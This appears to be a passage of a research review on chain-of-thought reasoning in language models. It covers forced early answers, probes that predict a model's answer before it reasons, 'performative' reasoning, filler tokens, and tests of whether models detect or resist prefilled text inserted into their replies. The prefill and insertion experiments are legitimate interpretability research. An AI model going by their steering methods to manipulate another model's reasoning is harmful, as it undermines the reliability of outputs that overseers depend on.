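Forcing an immediate answer can also distort it. In one MATH-500 problem, the model has to find the number Remmy should multiply 10 by to get the same result as dividing 10 by 2/3. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, forced to fill in the box, wrote 10 × 3/2. When asked for the answer instead, it used 84 tokens and gave the correct 3/2. The forced answer contains the right number, so the model evidently knew the rule but answered a slightly different question. Ariel and colleagues accept that starting a reply for a model and cutting it short can change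 the answer, and that neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning.

### Forecasts that reasoning seldom changes

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) forced immediate answers from a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events. Each prompt contained a question and some news articles. They sampled ten ordinary responses and ten forced ones, which began with an empty thinking block and the opening tag of the answer.

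The forced answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two sets of questions from Al Jazeera. The model stated nearly the same confidence with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test. Reasoning raised accuracy on the main test by only 1.9 points.

When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the model presumably switched to a different wrong answer. This explains how a third of the answers can change while accuracy barely changes.

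The 67% would be easier to interpret if we also knew how often two sets of reasoned answers agree. A smaller model from the same family gave its most common answer 66% of the time at a low temperature and only 30% of the time at a high one. Some of the mismatches are therefore probably ordinary variation between runs, in which case reasoning changes even fewer forecasts than the 67% suggests.

Forecasting also requires little calculation. The smaller model was right 86–94% of the time when the correct answer appeared in the articles, and 26–33% of the time when it didn't. If the answer is neither in the articles nor in the model's memory, a longer chain of thought can do little to find it. We shouldn't expect the same result on AIME problems, where forced answers are almost always wrong.

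### When the answer settles

Researchers can force an answer at any point in the reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at successive steps, forced an answer each time, and compared it with the model's final answer. They also showed the same partial reasoning to Gemini-2.5-Flash and asked whether the reasoning had reached an answer yet and, if so, which one.

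On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the forced answers often matched the final answer from the start, while Gemini could identify it only later. On GPQA Diamond, the forced answers started near chance and improved gradually, at about the same rate as Gemini's. Boppana and colleagues measured the average gap between the two rates of improvement, with zero meaning that both improve together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.505 on MMLU-Redux and 0.010 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gaps were closer, at 0.334 and 0.185.

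They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's hidden states. On a question about what people meant by "New World Order", the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer more than 90% probability before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative". That seems too strong, because a model can have a likely answer and still benefit from checking it, even if most checks change nothing. Their data also suggest that backtracking isn't only for show. The model reconsidered, backtracked or suddenly realised something in 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps in the others. But uncertainty can't fully explain backtracking, since a forced "Okay" produces much more of it on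 the same questions.

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) measured whether the forced answers were correct, rather than whether they matched the final one. They cut the reasoning of three Qwen3 models and two GPT-OSS models at every tenth of its length, closed it, and measured the probability that each option letter would be the next token. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with all of it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, it rose from 40–50% to 61–79%. Accuracy rose most steeply in the last 40% of the reasoning, so cutting the reasoning short would have lowered accuracy considerably.

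Ballon and colleagues also report that 7–11% of the answers on GPQA Diamond and 4–5% on MMLU-Pro were right with no reasoning but wrong with full reasoning. They suggest that long reasoning sometimes leads models to wrong answers on harder questions.

Lucky guesses could account for most of these losses. Suppose a model first guesses at random among four options, then reasons its way to 60% accuracy. A quarter of its guesses are right, and if luck has nothing to do with how the reasoning turns out, 40% of those questions end up wrong:

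$$0.25 \times 0.40 = 10\%$$

With ten options and 70% accuracy after reasoning, the same calculation gives 3%. Both figures are close to the measured ones, even though the reasoning in this example never makes the model lose an answer it knew. In the response about the capital of Greece, however, the model wrote down the right answer before abandoning it. Counting only forced answers to which the model gave a high probability would help to distinguish answers the model knew and then lost from lucky guesses.

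Forcing an answer caused at least one measurement error. Qwen3-8B used the formatting for an answer box in 27% of its reasoning traces, which pushed the forced letter towards "A". This made its measured accuracy fall sharply between 90% and 100% of the way through the reasoning. In the R1-distilled models, Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers predicted the final answer less well than the probe did, perhaps because those models would not write the forcing text themselves.

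### First guesses that conflict with the reasoning

If a model already leans toward an answer before it reasons, it might reason longer when its reasoning leads to a different one. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 counts how many times a letter appears in a word. When forced to answer immediately, the model answers 2. When it reasons first, it correctly counts 3 near the beginning, then spends most of the response rechecking.

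To measure the model's first guess, they prefilled the thinking block with "Let me answer him without thinking more.", closed it and added "Answer:". They collected 64 such guesses per question, using several similar templates, and compared them with the answer the model gave after reasoning. They measured the distance as the average absolute difference for numerical answers and as the share of guesses that differed for multiple choice. They then split each test's questions in half by how close the guesses were.

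In the table below, CharCount contains letter-counting questions like the one above, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles about everyday knowledge. First-guess accuracy is the accuracy of a majority vote over the 64 forced answers.

| Test and model | First-guess accuracy | Mean tokens, closer guesses | Mean tokens, distant guesses | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CharCount (Chinese), DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8% | 557 | 736 | 32% |
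| CharCount (Chinese), QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 716 | 866 | 21% |
| CharCount (Chinese), R1-distilled 14B | 17.3% | 944 | 1,229 | 30% |
| KnowLogic, DeepSeek-R1 | 29.4% | 2,966 | 4,214 | 42% |
| KnowLogic, QwQ-32B | 29.7% | 5,695 | 7,167 | 26% |
| KnowLogic, R1-distilled 14B | 24.9% | 5,714 | 6,928 | 21% |
| AIME24, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3% | 7,935 | 9,764 | 23% |
| AIME24, QwQ-32B | 0.0% | 10,240 | 13,522 | 32% |
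| AIME24, R1-distilled 14B | 0.0% | 8,882 | 12,710 | 43% |

The direction is the same in all nine rows, but difficulty could explain it, since hard questions lead to both bad guesses and long reasoning. Dang and colleagues reply that within a task, the models took about equally long to reach their first answer whether the guess was close or distant. This weakens that explanation, but a question can also be hard because the model remains unsure after it has an answer. On AIME24, each half has only 15 problems, and the distance between the guess and the correct answer may mostly reflect the size of the correct answer. One problem has the answer 211, and DeepSeek-R1's guesses were around 20. If its guesses are usually small, problems with large answers will count as conflicts.

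Dang and colleagues then deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the 14B model reached an answer in its reasoning, and let the model continue from its own reasoning alone. On AIME24, the average response shrank from 10,796 tokens to 7,706. The first answer came after 5,023 tokens, so the model wrote 54% less after that point. On the other four tests it wrote 31–36% less. Accuracy fell by about half a point on the letter-counting tests and rose on the others, partly because the model got stuck in repetitive loops less often.

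However, deleting the question both weakens the first guess and stops the model from rereading the conditions, so it has less to check the guess against. Comparing the reduction for close and distant guesses would have been more informative. Dang and colleagues tested this more directly by training the model towards particular first guesses. Wrong guesses made overthinking worse and accurate ones reduced it, which is better evidence that the conflict itself matters.

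### Extra tokens without content

On factual questions, Gekhman and colleagues recovered most of the gain from reasoning by replacing the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated over and over. Ballon and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with other text of the same length before forcing the answer, and found that the extra text helped much less on their multiple-choice tests. The table gives the range of results across five models and two tests.

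| Text before the forced answer | Change in accuracy compared with no reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 points |
| Reasoning about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |

Shuffled reasoning may help because it still contains useful terms and often the letter of the final answer. Reasoning about a different question can make answers worse, so text doesn't help just because it looks like reasoning.

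Both sets of results can be right. Random tokens are unlike normal text and might disturb the model, while a repeated sentence is harmless. Length may also matter, since Gekhman's filler stopped helping after about 2,000 tokens and reasoning on GPQA Diamond is often longer than that. The tasks differ too. Recalling a fact may need only more passes through the network, whereas a long calculation needs somewhere to store intermediate results. Repeating "Let me think." in Ballon's set-up would show which of these differences matters.

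The same control would be useful for forced openings. If replacing the extra text that a model writes after "Okay" with filler eliminated the accuracy gain, the gain would have to come from the text's content, not the number of tokens.

### Whether a model notices text it did not write

In all these experiments, the experimenter inserts text into the model's response. If the model detects that it did not write this text and that changes its behaviour, the results may be poor evidence of how it normally reasons.

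Wang and Mahajan tested this with harmless preferences, such as whether a model preferred indie or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the other option, as reasoning, as the start of the reply or as an earlier turn in the conversation. They counted a model as resisting if its final answer moved away from the inserted position, and as detecting the insertion if it reported it when asked afterwards.

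Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of the opposing insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text. It did best on inserted reasoning, which it resisted in 48.6% of cases. These rates depend heavily on the question, and with the most effective prompt it detected 95% of inserted reasoning. The open-weight models Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost nothing under the standard prompt.

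Detection depended mostly on style. When another model had reworded the text, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it were 4.7 times as high, but resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended on whether the text opposed the model's preference, which raised the odds of resistance by a factor of 6.5 to 32 across the eight models.

The shortest insertions were opening sentences of about 15 to 30 words, so the experiments don't directly test a one-word opening. "Okay" is likely to cause less of a problem, because it takes no position that a model could resist and one common word carries little style. Where the model often begins with "Okay" anyway, it has nothing unusual to detect. But Qwen3-8B almost never writes "Okay" after an empty thinking block, so in principle it could detect that the word is unusual there.

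The findings on formatting apply to short openings. When Opus 4.5 explained why it thought someone had inserted reasoning, it pointed to unusual structure in 97% of cases. This was mainly a visible thinking tag, which it rarely writes. In another test, software had added hidden tags to some messages, and removing the tags changed the detection rates. A missing line break before "Okay" might therefore matter more than the word itself.

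The concern is greater for longer text, such as the 200 tokens that Liu and colleagues kept after changing the first word, or the sentence "Let me answer him without thinking more." QwQ-32B tends to start reasoning again after "Okay, I think I have finished thinking.", which looks much like resistance. But resistance doesn't require recognition, and in Wang and Mahajan's experiments one often occurred without the other.

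Models also tend to go along with text they didn't write. When Wang and Mahajan replaced a turn in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on it. Ballon and colleagues took reasoning that led another model to wrong answers on GPQA Diamond questions and gave the first 80% of it to other, mostly stronger models. These models repeated the wrong answer 50–66% of the time when forced to answer at once, and 30–57% of the time when they could reason further first. They would have made some of these mistakes on their own, but the rates were lower when they received only the first 20%, so the text does seem to have influenced them.

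### Prefilling in closed models

Whether experimenters can prefill a closed model depends on the provider. Wang and Mahajan tried 75 combinations of model and provider, covering open and closed models from 14 developers. They gave each an unfinished sentence and checked whether it continued the sentence or started afresh. Only 23 combinations passed all the checks. The closed models they then tested were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

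Ariel and colleagues could also write the start of Qwen4-Max's replies. They note that the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let users switch reasoning off. To get a direct answer from these models, an experimenter has to ask for one or, if the provider allows it, write the start of the reply.

Forcing the first word of the reasoning requires more access than forcing an answer, because the experimenter must write inside the thinking block. For closed models that didn't allow this, Wang and Mahajan switched reasoning off and opened an imitation thinking block in the visible reply. A forced "Okay" in such a block might not affect the model the same way as one in its real reasoning.
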